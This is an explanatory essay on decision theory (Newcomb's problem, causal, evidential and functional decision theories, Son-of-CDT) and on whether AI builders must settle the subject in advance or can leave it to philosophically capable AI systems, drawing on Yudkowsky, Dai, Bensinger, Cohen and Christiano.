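# Philosophically competent AI as an alternative to solving decision theory in advance

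## Decision theories and the disagreement between them

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given the beliefs and preferences of an agent, which is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The philosophers, economists and computer scientists who work on it agree about most everyday choices, but they disagree about cases in which someone has predicted the agent's choice or a copy of the agent faces the same choice. AI systems may face such cases often, so the dispute now interests people who work on AI safety. Some want to settle it before anyone builds very capable AI, while others would rather build AI systems that reason well about philosophy and let those systems work it out.

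The rival theories agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome. To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if she performs the act, then adds up the results.

The theories disagree over the words "if she performs the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* (Paul Weirich, revised 2024) starts from a student who reasons that he should not study for an exam, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities have to depend on the act, and the theories differ over what kind of dependence counts.

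Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. She judges this by how probable each outcome is, supposing she learns that she has performed the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose causal effects she expects to be best, and ignores anything the act indicates but does not cause. The two theories agree that a student who wants to pass an exam should study, because studying is both good news about the exam and a cause of passing it.

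### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories disagree. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in his 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Nozick asked readers only to imagine having "enormous confidence" in a being that predicts their choices, while Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) quantify that confidence in *Functional Decision Theory*.

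In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed what she will do. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and it is empty if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor has left, and nothing she does now will change what is in the box.

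| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that each dollar is worth the same to her as any other, so that dollars can stand in for utility. An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction. If she takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full; if she takes both, it is 1% likely to be full. Her sums are:

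- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, and she would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. Nozick answered letters from *Scientific American* readers in Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, and reported that many of them had worked out that an accuracy of just over 50.05% would be enough.

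A CDT agent starts from the fact that her choice cannot affect the contents of the box. Whatever probability she gives to its being full, she must use the same probability for both options. If she thinks it 50% likely, her sums are:

- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The 50% is arbitrary. For any probability *p* that the box is full, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she always takes both. A CDT agent who understands her own reasoning will also realise that the predictor has probably foreseen this, so she will put *p* at about 1% and value taking one box at $10,000 and taking both at $11,000. The EDT agent agrees with her about the value of taking both boxes, but values taking one at $980,000 more than she does.

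Nozick gave an example that counts against one-boxing. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene that causes it also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he picks baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since playing baseball cannot change who his father was. Nozick thought Newcomb's problem was less clear than this but ultimately of the same kind.

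Nozick himself noticed a weakness in this example in 1969. The man already knows that he would prefer the academic life, and he should be able to learn as much about the gene from that preference as from his choice. Defenders of EDT have built on this point to argue that a self-aware EDT agent would not make the mistake. Their argument does not work in every case, as a blackmail example below shows.

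### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, can raise the same difficulty as Newcomb's problem without relying on a predictor, which can seem too fanciful to worry about. Two players, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The difficulty arises when the other player is an exact psychological copy of the agent, who reasons in the same way from the same considerations, and both players know this.

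A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her copy's, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her copy had cooperated too. She expects $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects.

The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis (1979) explained why in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars, and each who declines causes the *other* to receive a million. Each therefore faces an opaque box whose contents depend on the decision of someone who thinks as he does. Lewis sided with causal decision theory and held that taking the thousand is rational. The case is realistic for software, since anyone with the files can run the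 same program twice.

### What logical decision theories add

Logical decision theories (LDT) are a more recent family that includes functional and updateless decision theory. An agent following one chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* describes this as choosing the "logical output" of one's decision algorithm.

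Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed functional decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. An agent and her exact copy are related in the same way, and so, less perfectly, are an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of her.

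The theories then differ in what the agent alters when she imagines choosing otherwise. Write *V* for the value of the outcome and *a* for an option:

- EDT maximises E(*V* | act = *a*). The agent supposes that she has done *a* and updates all her beliefs accordingly.
- CDT maximises E(*V* | do(act = *a*)). The agent sets her act to *a*, follows its causal effects forward, and leaves everything else as it was.
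- Functional decision theory maximises E(*V* | do(output = *a*)). The agent sets the output of her decision function to *a*, then changes everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

In Newcomb's problem, the functional agent calculates the same expected values as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one. She cooperates with her copy because the same reasoning determines both choices. In Nozick's gene case, she chooses academia, as the CDT agent does, because the gene is not a prediction of her decision.

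A blackmail case shows a sharper difference from EDT. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, then writes to ask for $1,000. His letter explains that he sent it only because either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. An EDT agent pays, since paying would be proof that the house has no termites. CDT and functional agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Self-knowledge does not protect the EDT agent here, since she may know exactly how she reasons and still pay.

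In some cases, the functional agent also does better than both of the others. Suppose a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay. They can foresee this, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. A functional agent would pay, so she usually gets the lift.

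By the same logic, a follower of the theory should leave the extra $1,000 behind even if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and she can see the million, which many people find absurd. The theory is also unfinished. A given function cannot produce a different output from the same input, so the agent has to reason about what would follow from a logical impossibility, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a map of what depends on her decision function. They call working out such a map from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Ngo (2018), in *Decision Theory for AI safety*, likewise judged the theory appealing but underspecified. It is clear enough what the agent should do against an exact copy of herself, but the theory does not yet supply a procedure for dealing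 with programs that only somewhat resemble her.

### Why experiment does not settle the dispute

Someone could, in principle, run Newcomb's problem with real money. If the predictor were 99% accurate, people who took one box would win about $990,000 on average, and people who took both would win about $11,000. One-boxers and two-boxers would both expect this result. Some of Nozick's correspondents thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. He replied that a two-boxer fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks it right to take both boxes.

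The camps disagree about which comparison makes a choice rational. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the magazine, complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what one person stands to get from each option. On this view, a woman who takes one box and finds a million could have had another $1,000 by taking both. A logical decision theorist answers that if she had been someone who takes both, the box would most likely have been empty. No experiment can test this, because nobody can observe what the same person would have found had she chosen differently.

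Causal decision theorists explain their poor winnings in Newcomb's problem by saying that it rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can grant that a rational person who knew what was coming would train herself to be a one-boxer, while maintaining that the act itself is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be rigged. A mind reader might pay only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and this would not show that alphabetical choice is wise. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they decide. They propose to judge theories by how much their followers gain in "fair" problems of this sort.

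That proposal will not persuade a committed two-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no formal definition of fairness, and scoring theories by their followers' winnings already favors the one-boxers. They raise a similar objection to the argument that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, which assumes CDT by holding the prediction fixed while the choice varies. Both objections seem correct, so the two sides have no neutral test.

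### What philosophers think

Academic philosophers are divided too. In their most recent large survey, in October and November 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 people invited responded. Of the roughly 1,070 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. The other 30% gave another answer, such as that they were undecided. About two-fifths of all respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

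Specialists lean much more heavily towards two-boxing. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Of the first 148 letters that readers sent to Gardner's magazine column in the 1970s, 89 were for one box and 37 for both. The specialists' preference is limited evidence for two-boxing, because the group is small and people who find CDT persuasive may be more likely to take up the subject. Respondents also chose between boxes rather than theories, so the one-boxers among the philosophers may include followers of EDT, of LDT and of neither.

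### Must the builders of an AI choose?

The choice of decision theory would make no difference to most of what an AI system does, since the theories agree whenever an act is correlated only with things it causes. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to encounter exceptions frequently, because programs are easier to copy than people and often easier to predict. A system's developers may be among the predictors, if they decide what to do with it based on how they expect it to behave.

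A system in that position will act somehow, even if nobody picked a theory for it. Language models from early 2026 already tend to take one box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*. Still, the builders of such a system might not need to get the theory right at the start. A CDT agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would want to do so before any predictor examined it, and the resulting agent is called Son-of-CDT. An AI that was good at philosophy might instead be argued out of a mistaken theory, as people sometimes are. The builders need to choose the right theory in advance only if a system that starts with the wrong one couldn't correct it, or would correct it too late.

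## The case for settling decision theory before building advanced AI

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made decision theory an early priority. Its researchers imagined a "seed AI", a program that would examine its own parts and replace the flawed ones until it was far more intelligent than any person. They expected most of those parts to be flawed at first. Eli Tyre asked on the forum LessWrong why an AI that could improve itself would not also repair its own decision theory.

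Tyre was thinking of a worry he attributed to Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory. An AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats from agents it could predict but never meet, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. It might also do badly in commitment races, where each side gains by committing first. But the institute's researchers had found these dangers through reasoning, and a more intelligent AI could presumably do the same.

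One argument for settling decision theory first is that an AI that revises its own decision theory can settle on the wrong one. It has to use its existing decision procedure to choose the new one, and an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will not choose logical decision theory (LDT).

### Why a CDT agent builds Son-of-CDT

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite her own code on Monday and will face Newcomb's problem on Friday. She judges the rewrite, like any other act, by what it would cause, which depends on when the predictor reads her code.

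Suppose a two-boxing AI facing Newcomb's problem writes its successor on Monday, and the predictor will read the successor's code on Wednesday before filling the boxes. A successor that takes one box will almost certainly find the million, so the AI writes one that does. Some human two-boxers say they would do the same if they had to write a program for the predictor to inspect beforehand.

If the predictor read the AI's code on Saturday, nothing the AI writes the following Monday can affect the prediction. Whatever the prediction was, a successor that takes both boxes will get $1,000 more than one that takes a single box, so the AI writes a successor that takes both.

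By the CDT agent's standards, the best design is Son-of-CDT, which takes one box if the prediction depends on the rewrite and both boxes if it does not. An LDT agent would take one box either way, because in both cases the predictor was working out what the agent would do. By the CDT agent's calculation, an LDT successor would lose $1,000 in the Saturday case and gain nothing elsewhere to make up for it. More intelligence would not change her mind about this calculation, because she has made no mistake in it.

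The dividing line is whether the other agent's decision depends causally on the rewrite, not strictly a date. The successor would defect in a prisoner's dilemma even against a copy of itself, if the copy were so far away that no signal could ever pass between them.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI illustrated this oddity in the comments on Shlegeris's November 2019 post *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He imagined a woman who becomes a Son-of-CDT agent at 20. In an election where like-minded people would all gain by coordinating their votes, she will coordinate with friends who came to think as she does during the summer after that birthday. But if they think alike because they grew up together, she will treat their votes as independent of hers. Bensinger saw no principled reason for the distinction. A causal decision theorist does have one, because the woman could still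 influence what happened after her birthday but not what happened before it. So the oddity will mostly trouble people who already doubt CDT.

Yudkowsky concluded that decision theory has several "fixpoints", which are decision procedures that agents using them would choose to keep even if they could replace them. CDT is not a fixpoint, because a CDT agent would rather be a Son-of-CDT agent. Son-of-CDT is one, and LDT is meant to be another. An agent that improves itself may reach a fixpoint, but which one it reaches depends on the decision procedure it starts with.

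So the builders of an AI have less to settle than one might expect from the philosophical dispute. Philosophers usually offer CDT as a criterion for judging acts, and by that criterion the best act may be to build an agent that does not decide by CDT. A committed two-boxer who designs an AI is in much the same position as the agent on Monday, and would want the AI to take one box whenever the predictor examines it after it is built. She and an LDT theorist would still disagree about predictions made before the AI existed and about agents that it cannot causally affect.

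### The ultimatum game

Yudkowsky argued in a 2018 exchange that the remaining difference could make a CDT agent lose nearly everything. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal and knows that her LDT opponent will refuse any offer below $9.99. She will offer $9.99 and keep a cent, because any lower offer would leave her with nothing.

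She might hope to escape by rewriting herself. A successor that never offered more than $5 would do well against an opponent who studied the successor's policy and settled for half. But her LDT opponent, as Yudkowsky describes him, has already simulated her reasoning and will refuse low offers from anything she builds. She can predict this too, so her options are:

| Successor she builds | Opponent's response | Successor gets | Opponent gets |
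|---|---|---|---|
| Never offers more than $5 | Refuses | $0 | $0 |
| Offers $9.99 | Accepts | $0.01 | $9.99 |

She builds the successor that offers $9.99, and her opponent gains from his stubbornness only because she reasons this way. An LDT agent in her place would notice that his policy depends on a prediction of her response. She would refuse, and an opponent who foresaw this would gain nothing by demanding $9.99. The CDT agent may understand all this, but she treats his policy as a fact that her choice cannot change. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents and the agents they build lose every contest over who commits first.

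### Whether the successor would really lose

Yudkowsky was replying to Michael Cohen, who thought that a superintelligent CDT agent would almost certainly be good enough if it was aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals people wanted it to. Cohen put the probability of an "existential win" above 99%. He asked why such an agent could not make itself unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed.

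Yudkowsky's answer is that the rival will ignore the change, but this requires the rival to tell which agents to exploit. Cohen doubted that anyone could define that group. If "son" means any agent created after a CDT agent, then every agent built from now on qualifies, because some people have already reasoned by CDT. An LDT system would get the same one-cent treatment if its builder had a causal decision theorist among their ancestors. Defining which later programs count as the same agent is no easier, particularly when an AI can run as several instances that diverge.

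Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen objected that what a CDT agent builds depends on the facts, including which adversaries it expects. If an LDT agent would deal fairly with at least one design the CDT agent could build, the CDT agent will build that one. If the LDT agent would deal fairly with none of them, it must be judging them by their ancestry, which brings back the problem of where to stop.

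Cohen's argument seems stronger, though Yudkowsky might be able to repair his position. An LDT agent could make Yudkowsky's demand only when the builder used CDT to choose the design and anticipated the demand, since the demand influences the builder only in that case. This would spare the LDT system with an unlucky ancestor. But the agent would then need to know how the builder had reasoned, and the design alone might not reveal that.

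Linda Linsefors asked how the LDT agent would learn the successor's history. The successor could disguise itself as an agent that had always followed LDT, or leave its origins unclear. Suppose that true LDT agents offer $5 and never more, that disguised successors will pay up to $9.99, and that the opponent assigns probability *q* to facing a disguised successor. Demanding $9.99 earns the opponent an expected *q* × $9.99, while accepting $5 from everyone earns $5, so the demand is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 50%. A successor could therefore do well if there were plenty of true LDT agents to hide among, but it would do badly if other AIs could reconstruct its history.

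Cohen's other objection was that the first superintelligent AI would have no rivals to fear because, if it were powerful enough, it would prevent any from arising. Cohen argued that an AI that could not do this would not have delivered an existential win anyway, so once its builders knew how to achieve that much, a better decision theory would add nothing. He admitted that relying on this point conceded a good deal. The objection does not apply if several developers build comparable systems at about the same time. It also does not cover agents in distant parts of the universe, with whom an LDT agent might cooperate by predicting them and a Son-of-CDT agent would not. It is unclear how much that lost cooperation matters, because we don't know whether such agents exist or whether anyone can predict them well enough.

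The argument for the exploit remains informal. When Christopher Leong asked for a paper showing how LDT agents could carry it out, Yudkowsky referred him to a general account of logical decision theories. The argument that a CDT agent would not build an LDT agent is much stronger than the argument that the CDT agent's successor would lose nearly everything to an LDT agent.

### Delegating a question that nobody can answer

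An AI might also approach decision theory as an open philosophical question, as people do, instead of using its current theory to choose the next. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of plan in 2012. He thought an AI could in principle compute the answer to a philosophical question that its builders could not answer, but he doubted that they could know in advance that a given computation would produce the right answer. Philosophical problems are hard, he wrote, because "we don't know what procedure will output the right answer", not because they need more computing power than a human brain has. If people had the procedure, they could probably work out the answer themselves. He compared the plan to a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

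People often trust a method before they know its result. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai gives the example of factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than looking for the factors directly. Anyone can see that dividing 8,633 by each prime in turn will eventually find its factors, and can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. A programmer can also trust a chess program that plays far better than she does, because it wins its games.

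We have reason to trust each of these methods without already knowing the answer. A proof shows that the factoring method works, and its results are quick to check. The chess program has a record of wins. Philosophers have no proof that a method leads to true conclusions and no quick way to check them, and they agree on too few answers to have much of a record of success. So Yudkowsky was right that trusting a computation about free will is harder than trusting one about prime numbers.

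Yudkowsky's further claim, that anyone with the right procedure could run it with little computing power, is less persuasive. Finding a number's factors by dividing by each prime in turn is a simple procedure, but it quickly becomes impractical as numbers get larger. A good philosophical method might likewise require comparing an enormous number of arguments and examples. Yudkowsky assumed it would not, and the slow progress of philosophy is compatible with either view.

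The objection also applies to the people who would settle decision theory in advance. They do not know the answer either, and they have no proof that their own way of thinking will lead them to it. Dai raises a version of this problem when a commenter suggests verifying that an AI has no decision-theoretic flaws. Nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, and any proposed definition might itself be flawed. Researchers could not rule out having missed a mistake, however long they searched. Yudkowsky's argument therefore leaves open whether human reasoning about decision theory deserves more trust than an AI's. Researchers can at least follow each step of their own arguments, which is an advantage if the AI's arguments are too long or too strange to follow.

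### Whether people could settle it in time

LDT is the solution that MIRI's researchers favoured, and it does not yet handle some basic problems of coordination. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma can predict each other well. Each suspects that the other will cooperate 1% of the time with anyone who follows this same policy, and will always defect against anyone who does not. With the payoffs from the earlier dilemma, a player who follows the policy expects:

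0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0.99 × $0 + 0.99 × 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

If one player departs from the policy, the other is certain to defect, and the first gets at most $1,000. So both players follow the policy, and each loses about $989,000 compared with full cooperation. In effect, each is blackmailing the other. Even an agent that can account for how others predict her can get stuck this way, and researchers have struggled to find a method that avoids this without leaving the agent open to exploitation.

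Experts are also far from endorsing LDT, though the extent of their opposition is disputed. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* sets out the charge that nearly all experts in decision theory reject functional decision theory. The reply is that this could be true only of academics who publish exclusively in philosophy journals, and that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and independent research organisations, where the theory has more support.

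Dai does not expect people to solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. But he thinks it is more tractable than most philosophical problems relevant to AI, because a good theory has to handle many test cases at once, which makes real progress easier to recognise. He concedes that the lack of clear progress in the years before he wrote counts against this view.

*Desiderata for decision theory* argues for starting work on the subject early because it may take a long "serial time", meaning that its steps have to follow one another and extra researchers would not speed it up much. But it leaves open whether AI needs a mathematical theory of decision-making at all, and suggests that researchers might first want to find that out. The argument for starting early is a good reason to fund some decision theorists, but a much weaker reason to hold back advanced AI until they finish.

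### Research to reduce confusion

In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger gives a reason for the research that does not depend on finishing it. He writes that MIRI was studying decision theory because the existing understanding of good reasoning had gaps, which were exposed by puzzles about coordination and about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. MIRI was not, he says, trying to make sure that AI systems were "decision-theoretic".

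He compares this with probability theory. An engineer who doesn't know the theory might be able to build a machine that reasons well about probabilities by trial and error, much as evolution produced human brains. But she would have trouble telling in advance which designs were promising, or finding the cause when one went wrong. Likewise, rocket engineers are much better off for understanding gravity, even though Newton's law of gravity is not a plan for a rocket.

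Bensinger also relays a more mathematical version of the argument from his colleague Soares. Let *f* be a function that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. Choosing well means finding an action that makes *f* large. But "if the AI takes that action" has a different meaning under each rival theory, so each theory gives a different *f*. Without a principled choice among them, the builders cannot say exactly what a good decision would be, even if the AI has unlimited time to search for one.

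According to the account that prompted Tyre's question, builders needed the right decision theory because an AI with the wrong one might suffer a catastrophe. In the 2019 discussion, Bensinger denied that this was the main motive. He said the motive had never been a fear that people would mistakenly believe CDT and build it into their systems. He did not mind if good reasoning arose in an AI without anyone designing it, as long as the system was safe and its builders could still see the properties that made it safe.

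If Bensinger is right, Tyre's question matters much less. The builders would want to understand decision-making even if the AI could repair itself, because they would want to predict what it would become. But the case for settling the theory *first* also becomes weaker, because a partial understanding would already be useful and the argument doesn't imply that the builders must wait for a complete one.

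Bensinger was writing years later, so his account does not show what motivated the early Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky was clearly thinking about exploitation in 2018, when he made the ultimatum-game argument, but even then he did not say that the first advanced AI had to follow LDT. He thought it should do a limited task, one just sufficient to stop someone else's unsafe AI from destroying the world. A CDT agent might be adequate for this if it thought only about a narrow range of things close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely rewrite itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, such as having an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, but he advised against trying those with a first system.

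Yudkowsky still wanted the builders to understand LDT, so that they would know which restrictions a CDT system needed. He compared them to programmers choosing between two sorting algorithms. He would trust a programmer who understood the more complicated algorithm but chose the simpler one because it was easier to debug. He would trust her less if she thought she could understand only the simpler one.

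Both men assumed that builders would deliberately choose how an AI reasons. Companies instead produced today's leading systems by training large neural networks, which did not require a theory of decision-making. Even in 2018, sceptics of MIRI's approach doubted that updateless decision theory would help anyone understand AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Others answered that probability theory, game theory and ordinary decision theory had all contributed to building such programs. The success of neural networks does not refute Bensinger, who had allowed for success by trial and error, and developers still have trouble predicting what their systems will do. But a better decision theory is now less likely to solve that problem, because the developers of a trained network have no obvious place to put one.

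### Whether intelligent agents converge

Tyre's optimism depends on the assumption that sufficiently capable agents will tend to arrive at the same decision theory. Participants in the discussion that followed his question disagreed about this.

The sceptics compared decision theories to values. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible will not stop wanting this when it becomes more intelligent; it will just make more of them. Similarly, a more intelligent CDT agent will be better at finding the acts with the best effects, and nothing will push it to care about anything else. The evidence for this view is that CDT and EDT agents would end up as different kinds of agent if each rewrote itself by its own standards.

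Opponents found it hard to believe that more intelligent agents would fail to cooperate even with their own copies. Son-of-CDT, the agent that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent would rewrite itself into, partly supports them because it cooperates with copies whose behaviour depends on the rewrite. But it does not cooperate with other copies, so the convergence on cooperation is only partial.

The opponents then compared decision theories instead to "priors", the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and it lands heads ten times in a row. Each head doubles the odds that it is two-headed, so ten heads multiply them by 1,024. Someone who began by thinking this 50% likely is now 99.9% sure, and someone who began at 10% is now 99.1% sure. But someone who began at zero stays at zero, however many heads come up. Agents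 with different priors tend to converge if they agree about what is possible, and otherwise may never converge. On this view, decision theories fall into classes in the same way, and agents converge within a class but not between classes. One proponent guessed that all the minds anyone builds will belong to a single class, but had little confidence in this.

A CDT agent gives no weight to non-causal connections between her act and the outcome, much as the stubborn observer gives no probability to a two-headed coin. Seeing one-boxers get rich will not change her mind, since she already expected it. If an AI is like this, its builders' initial choice of decision theory matters a great deal. If it gives even a little credence to several decision theories, further thought might bring it closer to agents that started with different leanings. The analogy is limited, though, because nobody has a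 rule for updating on philosophical arguments that is as clear as the rule for updating on coin tosses.

The sceptics' view does not imply that people must settle decision theory first, just as they need not first settle every question about values. The participant who made the comparison with values also suggested that an AI could be "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would avoid actions that made sense only under a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and it would help them work out which theory they accepted. Its builders would need to make it cautious in this way, but they would not need to choose a decision theory first.

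Both comparisons also describe an agent that uses a fixed rule to judge every alternative to that rule. People do not always reason this way. A philosopher may two-box for years, then read an argument and change her mind without first calculating that the change would have good effects. Dai drew this distinction in his reply to Tyre. He said an AI should ideally do philosophy first and solve decision theory for itself, though he thought an AI that did the philosophy badly would be a serious risk.

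## The proposal to let AI systems work out decision theory

In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai considered how an AI might deal with philosophical problems that nobody has solved. He had in mind an AI powerful enough to determine the future of the universe. It would need to know what is valuable, and it would also need answers in decision theory, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of mathematics. Otherwise it might go on making bad decisions forever. He saw three ways for its builders to proceed:

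- Normative AI: the builders solve the problems themselves and code in the answers.
- Black-box metaphilosophical AI: the builders program the AI to use the minds of human philosophers to solve the problems, without understanding what "doing philosophy" is.
- White-box metaphilosophical AI: the builders understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, and they code in the algorithm.

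Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people should answer its questions. Builders could also combine these approaches, for example by having an AI learn from philosophers with the help of a partial account of what philosophers do.

### Dai's objections to each approach

Normative AI requires solving hard problems, and philosophers have made slow progress on some of them over centuries. Dai added that the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet. They can foresee some, such as the puzzles that arise when someone can copy an agent, but they cannot know what they have missed. A decision theory that handles every case they considered might still fail in others.

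Dai worried that builders cannot easily test or debug a black-box design, because they do not understand the process inside it. Some of these designs also require the AI to become extremely powerful before it can do any philosophy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed defining an AI's goals by what people would conclude after a very long process of reflection, and the AI would need enormous computing power to work out those conclusions. Dai saw no safe way to test such a system and no reason to expect it to behave well before its philosophical ability matched its power.

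One commenter replied that people could test the philosophers and the AI separately. If scientists learned to emulate human brains on computers, they could check the emulated philosophers in the usual way. They could also check, under controlled conditions, that the AI correctly ran simpler programs. The AI would only have to keep the emulated philosophers safe while they worked. Dai thought that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before accurate emulations, so the plan would come too late.

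Another drawback of the plan is that the AI needs some way of making decisions from the start, because it must protect the philosophers for a long time before they reach any conclusions. The commenter accepted this and listed decision theory among the few problems that the builders would still have to solve themselves.

Dai considered white-box AI perhaps the most promising approach. So few people had tried to specify philosophy as an algorithm that there was no strong evidence that it was too hard for people to do. But he saw no progress and no clear hint of how to begin. He concluded that people probably could not solve these problems with high confidence until they were much more intelligent, and he preferred to work on making people smarter first.

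Dai was pessimistic partly because he set a very high standard. He wanted an AI that would waste almost none of the future's potential value. When a reader later asked whether a "pretty good future" might require much less philosophy than the best possible one, Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but did not want to rely on it. The limited, single-task AI that Yudkowsky recommended building first would have to meet an even lower standard.

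In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019) added two possibilities that had made him slightly more optimistic. People might halt technological progress after developing AI but before colonising space, then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AI. Or they might build AI systems that defer to their users, and enough users might care about getting philosophy right.

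Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most hopeful about the systems that defer to users. He asked why people could not work out metaphilosophy with such a system, since its help should only make the task easier. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people had made little progress on it by the time AI reached human level, the AI probably could not help much.

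Shah pointed out that this could mean metaphilosophy is too hard for an AI of that level, which would be no reason for people to work on it now. It could also mean that the AI could not help because people had not worked on metaphilosophy, but he saw no argument for that. His reply seems right, because people learned to do philosophy without a theory of how they do it, and an AI might too. Dai granted this possibility but asked how anyone without such a theory would know whether the AI was helping or misleading them.

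### Indirect decision theory

Christiano argues in an undated essay, *Indirect decision theory*, that people can leave decision theory in particular to an AI. He starts with a goal that he cannot write down directly. Let *U*(*w*) be how good he would judge a possible world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection. He would like a powerful AI to choose the action *a* that maximises

E[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)],

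which is how good he would expect the world to be if the AI did *a*. But this runs into the difficulty that Soares described, because each decision theory interprets "if the AI did *a*" differently. Someone also has to supply probabilities for the possible worlds.

Christiano's solution is to apply the reflection to actions instead of worlds. Let *U*′(*a*) be how good he would judge the *action* *a* to be after idealised reflection. The AI then chooses the action that maximises

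E[*U*′(*a*)].

In Newcomb's problem, this AI would estimate how highly a person who had thought about the problem for as long as necessary would rate taking one box. The ratings would follow whichever theory the person would end up accepting, whether that is CDT, EDT or a theory that nobody has yet invented. The builders would therefore not need to decide in advance what "do(*a*)" means.

Christiano expects an AI to do any work on decision theory at least as well as he could. Until it finishes, its uncertainty about the ratings should lead it to act sensibly, much as he does now without a settled theory. He also thinks *U*′ is no harder to define than *U*, and perhaps easier. Possible worlds are so vast and complicated that people might have to become very different to judge them, whereas actions are "close to home".

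The person reflecting would often have to understand an action's consequences to rate it well. Christiano does not think this is too demanding, because the person only needs to be as wise as the AI. An action's hidden benefits cannot influence the AI's choice unless the AI can anticipate that the person would approve of them. Someone we trusted to judge the entire future would need to be much wiser than the AI.

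He admits that the proposal feels like a cheat. Changing the definition is supposed to remove only the danger that the builders will commit the AI to a mistaken one. The AI still has to work out what to do, and the change does not make that easier.

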